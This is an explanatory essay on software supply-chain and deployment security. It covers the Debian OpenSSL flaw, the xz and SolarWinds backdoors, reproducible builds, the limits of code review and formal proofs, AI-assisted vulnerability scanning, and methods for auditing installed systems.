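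Installing a corrected package did not repair existing keys. In the Debian security advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) told users to replace them all. Weimer also considered every DSA key used for signing or authentication on an affected machine compromised, wherever it had been generated, because DSA needs a new random value for each signature.

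Yilek and colleagues followed more than 50,000 web servers, of which 751 had weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. In *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, Böck (2024) found weak keys in 855 of 355,055 public records that organizations use for signing email. The same key appeared in 777 of the 855, and most of those 777 pointed to a single email company, so fewer than 855 organizations were careless.

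### Build instructions that were not in the repository

xz Utils is a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2024 an attacker used it to put a backdoor into the SSH login server OpenSSH. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, trace the attacker's involvement from October 2021 to March 2024. The attacker contributed useful code, took over much of the routine maintenance and became a trusted maintainer. Other accounts, probably fake, applied pressure on the project's mailing list.

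The project's developers worked in a public Git repository, while Linux distributions usually built their packages from a release archive that a maintainer prepared for each version. Such archives normally contain extra generated files that make building easier, so a difference from the repository was not suspicious.

The attacker split the xz backdoor between the Git repository and the release archives. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that most of it was in the repository, disguised as compressed test files. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and people cannot read them as they read source code. Only the release archives contained the instruction that started unpacking the hidden code during the build. Freund added in a later message that people who built xz from Git did not get the backdoor.

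The hidden instructions also checked the build environment and continued only on a common type of Linux machine, with particular build tools, and when someone was building a package for Debian or for a distribution that uses the RPM format. An investigator who compiled the same archive by hand might therefore have produced a clean program.

OpenSSH's own source does not use xz, so a reviewer of that source would have had no reason to look at xz. Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to notify systemd, the program that starts services, and this modification indirectly loads the xz library. The backdoor in xz then replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check signatures, which let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands on the machine without logging in.

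Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins had become slow. In one test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund disclosed the backdoor on March 29, 2024, before most distributions had put the two affected versions into their stable releases. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. That number doesn't measure how many programs were open to attack, because the backdoor targeted OpenSSH.

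Researchers have since tried to detect the backdoor automatically. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) presents Foreman, a tool that limits which files each stage of a build may read. When the researchers barred the compiling stage from reading the test files, Foreman reported exactly the two files that contained the malicious code. They knew where the code was hidden when they wrote this rule, but the rule is sensible for most projects and does not depend on details of the attack.

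*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) used AI models to compare the compiled library with an earlier version. GPT-5 classified the changes as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified them as harmless when using its own summaries, but as malicious when using GPT-5's. The test covers one famous case, which may have been in the models' training data. Comparing compiled versions is still promising because it examines the compiled code itself.

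Attackers had used release archives before, with less preparation. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes how, in 2010 and 2011, they broke into the servers that distributed two file-transfer programs, vsFTPd and ProFTPD, and offered versions with backdoors for several days. In 2021 attackers instead put a backdoor into the repository of the programming language PHP, where the developers noticed it before any official release.

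### Build machines and borrowed packages

In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, attackers installed malicious software on the machine that compiled Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Whenever the malicious software detected an Orion build, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original when the build was over. The attackers tampered with neither the repository nor the delivery of the program.

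SolarWinds then added its genuine digital signature to the result, which correctly showed customers that the update came from the company and that nobody had changed it since it was signed. Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected update, but the attackers went on to exploit only a small share of them. According to the US government, that share included nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

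A build can also go wrong because of its dependencies, the other packages that a program needs. Suppose a company keeps a private package called payroll-tools on an internal server. Its installer searches both that server and a public collection, and takes the highest version number it finds. If a stranger publishes a public package with the same name and a higher version number, the installer fetches the stranger's code. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan reported that this had worked at more than 35 organizations that had permitted such tests, including Apple and Microsoft.

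People call this dependency confusion. The program's source still refers to payroll-tools by name, and the installer follows its documented rules. The flaw is a configuration error, since the company could have configured the installer to get its private packages only from the internal server. A reviewer of the source would see the package's name but might not see where the installer looks for it.

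### Rebuilding the program and comparing

The most direct way to detect such differences is to rebuild the program and compare the result with the shipped copy. The two normally differ even without tampering, because compilers and packaging tools record details such as the build time or a folder name. A build is reproducible if the same source and instructions always produce the same artifact, bit for bit. Lamb (2025), in *free software activities in october 2025*, describes the aim as letting several independent parties agree on whether someone has compromised a build.

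Such a comparison only tests the step between the rebuilder's source and the artifact, so its value varies from case to case.

| Case | Would an independent rebuild differ from the shipped program? |
|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | Only if the rebuilder had a clean copy of the compiler |
| Removed password erasure | No, the same optimizer would remove it again |
| Debian's OpenSSL | No, if the rebuilder used Debian's edited source |
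| xz Utils | Not from the release archive, but yes from the repository |
| SolarWinds | Yes, but outsiders did not have Orion's source |
| Dependency confusion | Yes, if the rebuilder's installer fetched the private package |

Debian has gone furthest in making this a requirement. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian would keep new packages out of "testing", the collection that becomes its next release, if they could not be reproduced. Packages in testing that are already reproducible must remain so. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, runs a service that independently rebuilds Debian's official packages. In April 2026, it also reported on a monitoring system for NixOS and new support for reproducibility checks in openSUSE's build service.

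Estimates of how much of Debian is reproducible depend on which packages one counts. In May 2026, the Linux news site It's FOSS reported that 23,731 packages had been reproduced and 414 had not, a rate of 98.29%. That figure covers only packages that are the same for every type of processor, which are often easier to reproduce because many contain no compiled code. Reproducible Builds' test pages cover all source packages and list 35,675 of 37,469, or 95.2%, as reproducible on ordinary PC processors. Another 3.4% could be built but gave different results.

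Both percentages count a small game and the core of the operating system equally. Debian's list of exceptions has included the package "linux", apparently the kernel, since June 2026. The kernel has more power over the machine than any other program, so this exception matters more than hundreds of unreproducible games. Because the package fails the test, outsiders cannot yet use a rebuild to rule out tampering, but the failure does not suggest that anyone has tampered with it.

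A distributor can also undo a developer's work on reproducible builds. In October 2025 the Reproducible Builds project reported that Google's Play Store had broken them for the messaging app Signal. Users who want to compare the app on their phone with the published source need Google's cooperation as well as Signal's.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Reproducible builds do not help against Thompson's backdoor if everyone rebuilds with the same corrupted compiler. David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It checks a suspect compiler binary using that compiler's source code and a second compiler, preferably from unrelated developers.

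1. Compile s with T. The result, A₁, contains different instructions from A because T translates differently, but it should behave as s specifies.
2. Compile s with A₁. Call the result A₂.
3. Compare A₂ with A, bit for bit.

Let A be a compiler binary, s its source code, and A₁ the binary produced by compiling s with a second compiler, T. If A is a faithful translation of s, then A and A₁ are two versions of the same program and must produce the same output from the same input. Compiling s with A produced A itself, so compiling s with A₁ must produce an identical binary, A₂. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not, A₁ and A₂ are clean, and A₂ differs from A.

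The method requires the compiler to give the same output every time for the same input, and A to be able to reproduce itself from s. T can be slow and can even contain backdoors, as long as it compiles s correctly and none of the backdoors affect A₁ or A₂. Wheeler used the method to confirm that a version of GCC matched its source code, and to detect a backdoor of this kind that had been deliberately added to a Lisp compiler.

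A match proves that the compiler corresponds to its source, so reviewing the source is worthwhile again. The source itself could still be harmful, and a corrupted processor or operating system could still interfere with every step. The test would also not detect the compiler's removal of the password erasure, because the code that removes it is in the compiler's source.

### Signed records and fixed versions

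A signed build record is a statement, usually produced by an automated build service, that a particular artifact came from a particular version of the source. The record identifies the artifact by its hash, so a changed file no longer matches. If distributions had accepted only archives that a build service generated from the public repository, the attacker could not have added the extra build instructions to the xz archive by hand.

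But a record is only as reliable as the system that signs it. The attackers in the SolarWinds case controlled the build machine, and a record made there would have named the correct source for a program they had altered. If a malicious change in the repository, like the one in PHP, had reached a release, the record would still have been accurate. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* therefore proposes combining public logs of signatures with review by several people and trial runs in isolation. This would have made the xz attack harder, although an attacker with several false identities might pose as some of the reviewers.

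Developers can also pin their dependencies to exact versions. An estimated 2.75% of servers in the MCP census had dependencies that were not pinned this way. The strongest form of pinning includes the package's hash, so in the payroll example the installer would reject the stranger's package, whatever its version number.

In March 2025, attackers took control of tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 projects used in their automated builds on GitHub. They changed its existing version labels to point to malicious code that printed passwords and other secrets in the build logs. Projects that had pinned a label received the malicious code, but those that had pinned the hash of an earlier version did not.

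In September 2025 attackers tricked a developer into revealing a login for npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, and published malicious versions of popular packages including debug and chalk. The malicious versions had new numbers, so projects that had pinned older ones were safe until they updated, which developers eventually have to do because old versions accumulate known flaws. Pinning also doesn't help if the pinned version is itself malicious. Someone who pinned the xz 5.6.1 archive by its hash would have received the backdoor every time.

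## What code review and proof can establish

Suppose that reproducible builds, signed records and pinned versions all work, so that every installed copy of the file viewer matches the source code that experts reviewed. The copy on the laptop is still safe, and the copy on the company server still exposes the payroll. This suggests a general argument about code review:

1. Code review examines only the source code.
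2. Two installations of identical source code can differ in security.
3. So no verdict that depends on the source code alone can be right about both installations, unless it is conditional on the environment.

Both installations have the same source code, so a reviewer who judges only the code must give both the same verdict, "secure" or "insecure". If one installation is secure and the other is not, that verdict is wrong about one of them. The reviewer can avoid this by saying that the viewer is secure wherever everyone who can reach it is allowed to read every file its account can open. Anyone who knows the two machines can then work out whether each installation is secure.

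This argument doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill. Even someone who found every coding fault in the viewer would have to give the laptop and the server the same verdict. But the argument applies only where installations differ. If a login program accepts any password, a reviewer can call it insecure without asking where people will run it.

### Where does the source end?

In practice, reviewers often see more than the program's instructions, because many projects now keep container descriptions and infrastructure files in the same repository as the code. The boundary between code and configuration is unclear. In the NIST guidelines for developers, Black and colleagues exclude configuration files and file permissions from their scope, but suggest that a human reviewer check whether the software has a secure default configuration.

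Suppose the company keeps a deployment file next to the viewer's source, and this file makes the viewer run as administrator and listen on every interface. A reviewer can then see both mistakes. Counting the file as part of the source also helps because the laptop's owner has a different file or none at all. The two installations no longer have identical source, so the reviewer can give a separate verdict on each.

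But the same argument applies to whatever the repository leaves out. Two companies could use the same viewer and the same deployment file, with only one of them behind a firewall. An administrator could change a setting by hand after installation. The file doesn't show whether the documents on the disk are public scans or payroll records. The argument would fail only if the repository described everything that affects security, including the kind of processor behavior that Spectre exploits, which programmers had not thought to write down.

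Reviewers can also guess where people will run a program. Suppose 900 of 1,000 copies of the viewer are on private laptops and 100 are on exposed servers. The verdict "secure" would be wrong about the 100 servers and "insecure" would be wrong about the 900 laptops, but the first mistake could do far more damage. The reviewer therefore has a good reason to recommend requiring a login, though that advice depends on knowledge of users as well as the source code.

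The company needs to know whether its server is vulnerable, which a judgment about the program alone does not settle. Someone who accepts Du and Mathur's strict definition of a secure program might make such a judgment, calling the viewer insecure everywhere and denying that the two installations differ.

### How well people and tools find coding faults

So far the argument has allowed for a perfect reviewer. Real reviewers miss a lot, even when the faults are in the source. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. It had seven known vulnerabilities of three types:

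- SQL injection, in which a visitor's input becomes part of a database command
- cross-site scripting, in which it becomes a script that runs in someone else's browser
- cross-site request forgery, the attack that Spring Security blocks by default

None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, perhaps because some people report more of whatever looks suspicious. If so, a long list of findings is weak evidence that someone read the code carefully.

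What reviewers are told to look for may matter more than their experience. In a later online experiment with 150 participants, most with at least three years of professional experience, asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the code, brought no significant further improvement. A report that a program has been reviewed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the reviewer was looking for.

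Static analyzers, which examine code without running it, don't overlook security through fatigue or forgetfulness, as a human reviewer might. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 of them from research papers published up to the end of 2024. On average, an analyzer could detect 2.75 types of weakness. Only 11.8% of the papers reported finding a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, and 18.3% reported one that the software's developers had confirmed or that had received a catalog number.

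Those percentages are shares of papers, not of warnings, and papers that never tried to exploit their findings are counted as finding nothing exploitable. The tools may therefore be better than the percentages suggest, but this is hard to tell because most of the papers used small sets of test programs that their own authors had assembled, and 147 of them discussed no limitations.

The survey gives clearer evidence about what the tools look for. Hermann and colleagues counted 316 detectable weaknesses in the category for badly handled input and only 4 in the one for component interaction, the category that seems closest to the SunOS case. The categories overlap, so the numbers are only a rough guide. Misconfiguration got comparatively little coverage, and only one of the 246 tools could analyze files for Ansible, a program that sets up machines from instructions in those files.

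Some of the neglect is understandable, since a tool that reads only code often lacks the information needed to judge a problem like the viewer's missing login. Black and colleagues note that static analyzers have difficulty with authentication and access control, and usually cannot determine whether a weakness is an actual vulnerability or whether something else in the application makes it harmless.

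### AI reviewers

AI models now find many more coding faults than before. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives technology companies and open-source developers access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities when it used the model to examine its browser Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as a comparable scan with an older Claude model had found in Firefox 148.

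Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). Discussions of the program also cite a much larger figure, 37,966, which is the number of "candidates". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes what had happened to the findings in Anthropic's public ledger.

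| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 4,866 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Total in the ledger | 7,349 |

The security company VulnCheck considers these results disappointing. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cites the 217 fixes and the burden on the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two accounts, concludes that part of the criticism is justified and part relies on a reading that Anthropic's figures do not support. Either count is a poor measure of accuracy, because a vulnerability can be real even if nobody has had time to repair it.

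A better measure is the share of findings that turn out to be real. Anthropic reports 94.2%, but only for findings that outside security firms have examined. By October it had found more than 29,000 candidates and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It prioritizes those that look most serious, so the rest may be less reliable.

The developers of curl, the download tool, had a worse experience with OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans a project's repository and the maintainers check the results. *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the project joined at the end of October 2026 and received its first reports on November 5. According to Infosecurity Magazine, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg had assessed 34 reports, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. This is only one project, but it shows why the 94.2% figure should not be applied to unchecked reports.

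None of these figures measure how well AI reviewers find faults that are visible only after deployment. They come from scans of software projects and do not separate coding faults from wrong settings. The scans go somewhat beyond reading code, since a program has to run before it can crash. But the program runs on Anthropic's machines, with whatever accounts, permissions and network those machines have.

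Researchers have tested AI on more than source code, including in the comparison of compiled versions of the xz library described earlier. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Such attacks target running systems and may well exploit wrong settings, so the result suggests that AI could be useful for examining installed systems. It doesn't show how many configuration errors AI would miss, because an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a reviewer has to find all of them.

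### Bugs in systems with proofs

A mathematical proof is the strongest form of review because it covers every possible input, including those that no reviewer would think of. Developers write a precise specification of what the program must do, then construct a proof that the code satisfies it. A program called a verifier checks each step of the proof.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three research systems with such proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of data on several machines and keeps the copies consistent with a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing the systems, and found 16 bugs.

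| Where they looked | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve any program, however wrong, after part of the verifier had crashed |
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | Verdi deleted its old saved data before writing the new version, so a crash in between lost both |
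| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

The interface is a thin layer of code that connects the proved part of the system to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof relied on the network delivering every message exactly once, but its interface used UDP, which can lose or repeat messages. Verdi's interface had a flaw similar to the one in uux. It did not escape the spaces and line breaks that separate commands, so a user could hide several commands inside one.

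One of the 11 bugs involved code generated from the proved part of Verdi. If one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another could run out of a kind of working memory while preparing the missing entries, and crash. The steps in the code were correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory they would need.

Two of the tool bugs, one of them a packaging mistake, could together have given someone a "verified" program that nobody had verified. IronFleet packaged a 64-bit proving program with 32-bit libraries, so the prover failed to start. The tool that should have detected the failure stopped reading the error messages too early and reported success.

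The specification bug in IronFleet was more debatable. The system did filter out repeated requests, but Fonseca and colleagues switched the filter off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification lacked this requirement and did not consider that a bug. As with the viewer's security policy, people expected the program to guarantee different things.

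For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from a single year about four widely used systems without proofs, and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing bug totals, because those systems are much larger and their bugs were found by a different method. Still, they searched the three proved systems for protocol bugs and found none. That is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered, though three research prototypes are a small sample.

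Most of the 16 bugs were ordinary mistakes in code that anyone could read, and the researchers found them partly by reading it, so the study is not evidence about bad installations. Each bug either made one of the proof's assumptions false or meant that the proof established less than users might expect. The researchers also used the assumptions to decide where to search. The interface code, specifications and supporting tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, and tests aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

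### What seL4's developers claim

seL4 is a kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Its developers have proved, among other things, that no program can change data without authority. They publish the conditions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The table gives the main ones in simpler words.

| Assumption | Details |
|---|---|
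| The hand-written assembly code is correct | About 340 lines in the version for ARM processors |
| The start-up code leaves the kernel in the right state | About 1,200 lines |
| The hardware behaves as the mathematical model predicts | Nobody has tampered with it, and it operates under suitable conditions |
| No other device overwrites the kernel's memory | Devices that can write to memory directly are either absent or well behaved |
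| The model includes every way in which information can leak | The developers know that this is false |

The last assumption matters only for the proof that secrets stay secret. The developers acknowledge that it is false and claim only that secrets do not leak through the channels the model includes. The model does not include timing, so an attack like Spectre could reveal a secret without contradicting the proof.

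For some types of processor, a separate tool checks the compiled kernel against its C source, so users do not have to trust the compiler and it is not on the list. If that tool works correctly, it would detect a backdoor that the compiler added to the kernel, like the one Thompson's compiler added to the login program.

Configuration is part of the claim too. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research organization where the team worked, explain that the assumptions of the proof about information flow formally state how to configure the kernel so that it enforces a given policy. They also require the user to disable direct memory access by devices. The project's overview of its proofs, published by seL4, warns that not every property holds on every platform and in every configuration, and refers readers to a list. An honest summary of the secrecy result might be:

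*On a listed platform and in a listed configuration, if the assembly code, start-up code and hardware behave as assumed, no program can read data without authority through any channel in the model.*

The company's staff could check a claim like this against their own server by looking up the platform, comparing the configuration and finding out which devices can write to memory. The shorter claim "seL4 is secure" would give them nothing to check. The developers argue that assumptions are not a weakness, because a complete list leaves people with a few small, specific things to examine instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is persuasive as long as somebody does examine them. The developers have reviewed the assembly and start-up code by hand, but they cannot inspect each customer's hardware.

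Most software will never have a proof, but its makers can still state the conditions their security claims depend on. In their guidelines, Black and colleagues warn that even software with no identified vulnerabilities can be open to attack if its installation, operation or maintenance introduces them. A thoroughly checked program is still insecure if strangers can modify its files. The guidelines therefore recommend that software come with secure default settings, and that its makers warn customers that using any setting not explicitly permitted invalidates the security claims.

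They also recommend that developers verify all valid settings, which is difficult because a program with just 20 independent on-off settings has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible configurations. Developers can test a selection of these or permit fewer of them. Permitting fewer makes the security claim easier to justify, but the claim is then useful to fewer customers.

### Why source code still deserves the attention

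An organization can accept the argument from identical source and still spend most of its security budget on code review, because coding faults remain numerous, as the Firefox results suggest. By November 2026, VulnCheck had credited 442 entries in the public catalog to Anthropic and estimated that they made up roughly 0.5% of the year's total, which implies nearly 90,000 entries for the year. That total mostly excludes mistakes that a single organization makes on its own machines.

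Review's other advantage is that one correction in the source can protect every installation. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library, that would have let attackers forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The developers had to repair the flaw only once, although Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) says that billions of devices use the library.

Changes to the source code can prevent emergent faults, as MongoDB's localhost default and Git's stricter check on folder names did. A reviewer who considers what an inexperienced installer is likely to do can suggest such changes before anyone installs the program. Even a perfectly configured server is vulnerable if the program treats a permitted visitor's input as a command, so careful installation can't replace sound code.

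These benefits depend on people writing and installing patches. Anthropic knew of patches for about 12% of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had reported by November 2, and some maintainers have reportedly asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Until a patch arrives, operators can sometimes protect themselves by changing the environment, as they did by deleting the Proxy header to stop httpoxy attacks. To do that, they have to know which programs they are running and how those programs are exposed.

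## Auditing an installed system

A source code reviewer can state the conditions under which the file viewer is secure. An auditor must then check whether a particular machine meets them. This is much easier when someone has written the conditions down, but often nobody has, and the auditor must first work out what they are.

### Changing the environment on purpose

Du and Mathur, who defined a secure program as one that tolerates disturbances in its environment, designed a test called environment fault injection:

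1. Run the program and list its interaction points, the places where it uses something outside itself, such as a file.
2. At one of these points, change one property of that thing, such as the file's owner.
3. Let the program continue, and watch for a violation of the security policy.
4. Repeat with the next property, then move to the next point.

The changes imitate past attacks. For example, the tester reorders the folders in PATH or adds one, rather than filling PATH with random characters, which seldom causes a security problem. The tester does not have to work out how an attacker would make each change.

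Du and Mathur's worked example is lpr, the print command in the BSD version of Unix. Any user could start lpr, but it ran as root. The table shows what happened when lpr created a temporary file.

| Property of the file | Change made just before lpr creates it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A file with that name already exists | Violation |
| Ownership | The file belongs to someone else | Violation |
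| Permissions | The user may not write to the file | Violation |
| Link target | The name is a link to another file, such as the password file | Violation: lpr overwrites the password file |
| Contents and name | None, because lpr has not used the file before | Not applicable |
| Working folder | The user starts lpr from a different folder | No result given |

When a Unix program tries to create a file that already exists, the operating system normally follows any links, opens the existing file and empties it. An ordinary user's program would need permission to write to the file, but lpr ran as root, so the operation succeeded. The source code printed an error message if lpr could not create the file, but that check did not help here because nothing had failed. The programmers had assumed that the file did not exist yet or that it belonged to the user. The repair belongs in the code because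 they could have checked this assumption there.

Du and Mathur measure the quality of a test with two percentages. Fault coverage is the share of changes that the program tolerated, and interaction coverage is the share of interaction points that the tester disturbed. Suppose a tester makes 40 changes at five of a program's 20 interaction points, and the program tolerates 38. Fault coverage is 38/40, or 95%, but interaction coverage is only 5/20, or 25%. Even with 95% fault coverage, the program may fail at the 15 points the tester did not disturb.

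At the one point tested, lpr tolerated none of the four changes, so its fault coverage there was 0%. However, the last step of the written procedure divides the number of violations by the number of changes, which would give lpr 100%. Anyone comparing scores needs to know which formula the tester used.

Du and Mathur were still implementing the method in 1998. *Testing for Software Vulnerability Using Environment Perturbation* (Du and Mathur, 2000) reports their results for turnin, a 1,310-line program that ran as root and that Purdue students used to submit homework. They made 41 changes at eight interaction points. Nine led to violations and the other 32 did not, which gave a fault coverage of 78%.

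They then asked whether each of the nine assumptions was reasonable. They accepted the assumption that nobody had tampered with turnin's settings file, because the file and its folder were always protected. But they found it unreasonable to assume that anyone running turnin was allowed to read the list of projects, because a teaching assistant could replace the list with a link to the file of encrypted passwords, which turnin would then print. The university had used the program since 1993 and patched it after the report.

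Whether the settings file poses a risk depends on the installation. The same code would be vulnerable at a site where ordinary users could write to that folder. Fault injection therefore gives the auditor a list of things to check on the machine and the programmer a list of repairs.

Du and Mathur also tested parts of Windows NT that read the registry, a central store of settings. They found nine settings that any user could change and an attacker could exploit, and suspected another 20. One contained the name of a font file that Windows would later delete. If a user replaced it with the name of an important system file, Windows would delete that file instead when an administrator ran the relevant component. *Security Relevancy Analysis on the Registry of Windows NT 4.0*, by Du, Garg and Mathur, describes two general remedies: making the program reject bad values, or letting only trusted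 people change them. The second doesn't require changing the source code.

Newer tools automate much of this work. *Program Environment Fuzzing* (Meng, Duck and Roychoudhury, 2024) describes a tool that records everything a program receives from its environment, then replays the recording thousands of times with small changes. Even opening and closing a desktop calculator involves 674 ordinary files and seven connections to other programs. The tool found 33 new bugs in 20 well-known programs, and developers had confirmed 24 of them. One had been in the text editor nano since 2005. Nano reads a folder twice and could crash if the folder changed between reads.

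On the ten network programs in the sample, the tool found nine bugs, while each of two earlier tools that alter only network messages found two. In *Finding Bug-Inducing Program Environments*, Mirzamomen and Böhme (2023) similarly found 13 bugs in five of seven servers by altering databases, keys, media and settings files. A tool that altered only users' requests found none of these bugs. Such bugs matter most when someone with few privileges can change a file that a privileged program reads, which again depends on the installation.

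These tools detect crashes, hangs and memory errors. lpr did not crash when it overwrote the password file, so they would probably have missed the violation. A tool can detect such a violation only if a tester specifies what the policy forbids. Fault injection can also miss a vulnerability that requires two changes at once, or a change at a point the program never reached during the test.

### Comparing a machine with a baseline

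A configuration audit compares a machine's settings with a baseline, a written list of what they should be. COPS, an early tool for Unix, did this with about a dozen small programs. *The Cops Security Checker System* (Farmer and Spafford, 1990) explains that the tool looked for easily guessed passwords, important files that anyone could change, and similar problems in the programs that start with the machine. It found problems that could give an attacker root privileges in more than half of the systems Farmer and Spafford tested or heard about, though they did not know whether this was typical. Some machines had such problems when they arrived from the manufacturer.

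COPS reported problems but repaired none, because Farmer and Spafford knew that two sites with identical machines may have different policies.

Many organizations start from guides by the Center for Internet Security (CIS) or the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). Each rule in these guides gives a setting, its recommended value and the reason for it. One DISA rule for Windows Server 2016 reserves for administrators the right to back up files, which lets an account read files regardless of their permissions. The publishers also supply the rules in a format called SCAP, so that a tool can check a machine automatically and list any violations.

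Windows breaks most of these rules by default, so a long list of violations does not necessarily mean that the machine is badly run. Stöckle and colleagues report that organizations can rarely apply a published guide unchanged. An auditor who uses the unedited guide will therefore flag some settings that the company chose on purpose. A company needs its own edited baseline that gives a reason for each exception.

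A system can get a perfect score in an audit and still be vulnerable. A guide to Windows contains no rules about the company's file viewer. Aslam and colleagues expected tools like COPS to reveal most configuration errors, but considered environment faults hard to detect. A baseline could not catch the SunOS flaw because it came from the way exec and the shell interacted, not from a wrong setting.

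### Safe settings that are unsafe together

Most baselines check settings one at a time, so they can miss settings that are unsafe only in combination. The viewer can reasonably run without a login if it listens only on localhost, or listen on every interface if it requires a login. If it listens on every interface without a login, anyone who can reach it over the network can use it. OWASP's archived page on application misconfiguration warns of such combinations. Checking them all is difficult because even 20 settings form 190 pairs, and some problems involve three or more settings.

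File permissions can combine in the same way. Baldwin (1987), in *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security*, describes a machine at MIT whose managers intended it to be secure. Any user could gain control of it through three other people, here under invented names:

1. Alice disapproved of computer security and let everyone change the files in Alice's home folder. Unix runs commands from a file in that folder at each login, so anyone could obtain Alice's privileges. Alice belonged to a group called "games".
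2. The games group could change Bob's folder of personal programs. Anyone with Alice's privileges could replace one of those programs and wait for Bob to run it. Bob belonged to a group called "friends".
3. Charles had copied a friend's program without changing its permissions, so the friends group could still alter it. Charles had operator privileges, which were usually enough to gain full control of the machine.

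Alice's decision covered only her own files, and Charles had trusted only some friends. An administrator who looked at either permission alone might well have accepted it.

Baldwin's tool, Kuang, found the chain automatically. It contained rules about what the machine's programs do and how an attacker can turn one privilege into another. It followed these rules until it found every privilege each user could reach, so that an administrator could compare the result with the intended policy. The search took about 40 seconds for 1,100 users and 30 groups. Farmer and Spafford later included Kuang in COPS.

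Kuang could check each user separately because each of its rules required at most one privilege. Two people working together could therefore gain only the privileges that one or the other could gain alone. If some attack had required two privileges at once, the tool would also have had to check pairs of users, and 1,100 users form 604,450 pairs.

The tool's results were only as complete as its rules. For example, it did not look for extra accounts left by an intruder. It printed a warning when it found an unfamiliar program that ran with full privileges, so the administrator at least knew what remained unchecked.

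### Why a clean audit expires

Even with a security-conscious staff, one MIT system developed a serious vulnerability about twice a month. Many of these came from routine work. To update a system file, administrators would rename the old copy, create a new one and edit it. The new file received the default permissions instead of the old file's stricter ones, which usually made the machine vulnerable.

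People call this gradual change drift. If vulnerabilities appear at random at a rate of two a month, a machine that passes an audit today has about a 14% chance (e⁻²) of acquiring none in the next month. The rate will differ elsewhere, but an annual audit of that machine would have been nearly useless for most of the year. Farmer and Spafford advised administrators to run COPS regularly even if it found nothing at first. They also worried that people become complacent when a tool keeps reporting no problems.

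An audit can also go out of date even if the machine doesn't change. Computers that passed every known check in 2017 were vulnerable to Spectre, which became public the next January. The baselines change too, and by 2020 DISA's guide to Windows 10 had reached version 18.

### Scans and attempted break-ins

An auditor can scan a machine from outside by contacting it over the network and recording which ports respond. This tests the program, its settings and the firewall together, so it can reveal mistakes that inspecting files would miss. Suppose an administrator edits the viewer's settings file so that it listens only on localhost, but forgets to restart the viewer. The file now looks right, but a scan still finds the open port. The auditor still has to check file permissions separately and repeat the scan from inside the firewall.

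In a penetration test, people with permission try to break into a system. If they succeed, that proves the machine was vulnerable at the time, whatever anyone had assumed about it. Failure is much weaker evidence that the machine is secure. Suppose 50 of 100 servers are vulnerable, and a team can break into 60% of the vulnerable ones. It gets into 30 servers and fails on 70, of which 20 are vulnerable. A server the team fails to break into therefore still has a 29% chance of being vulnerable, down from 50% before the test.

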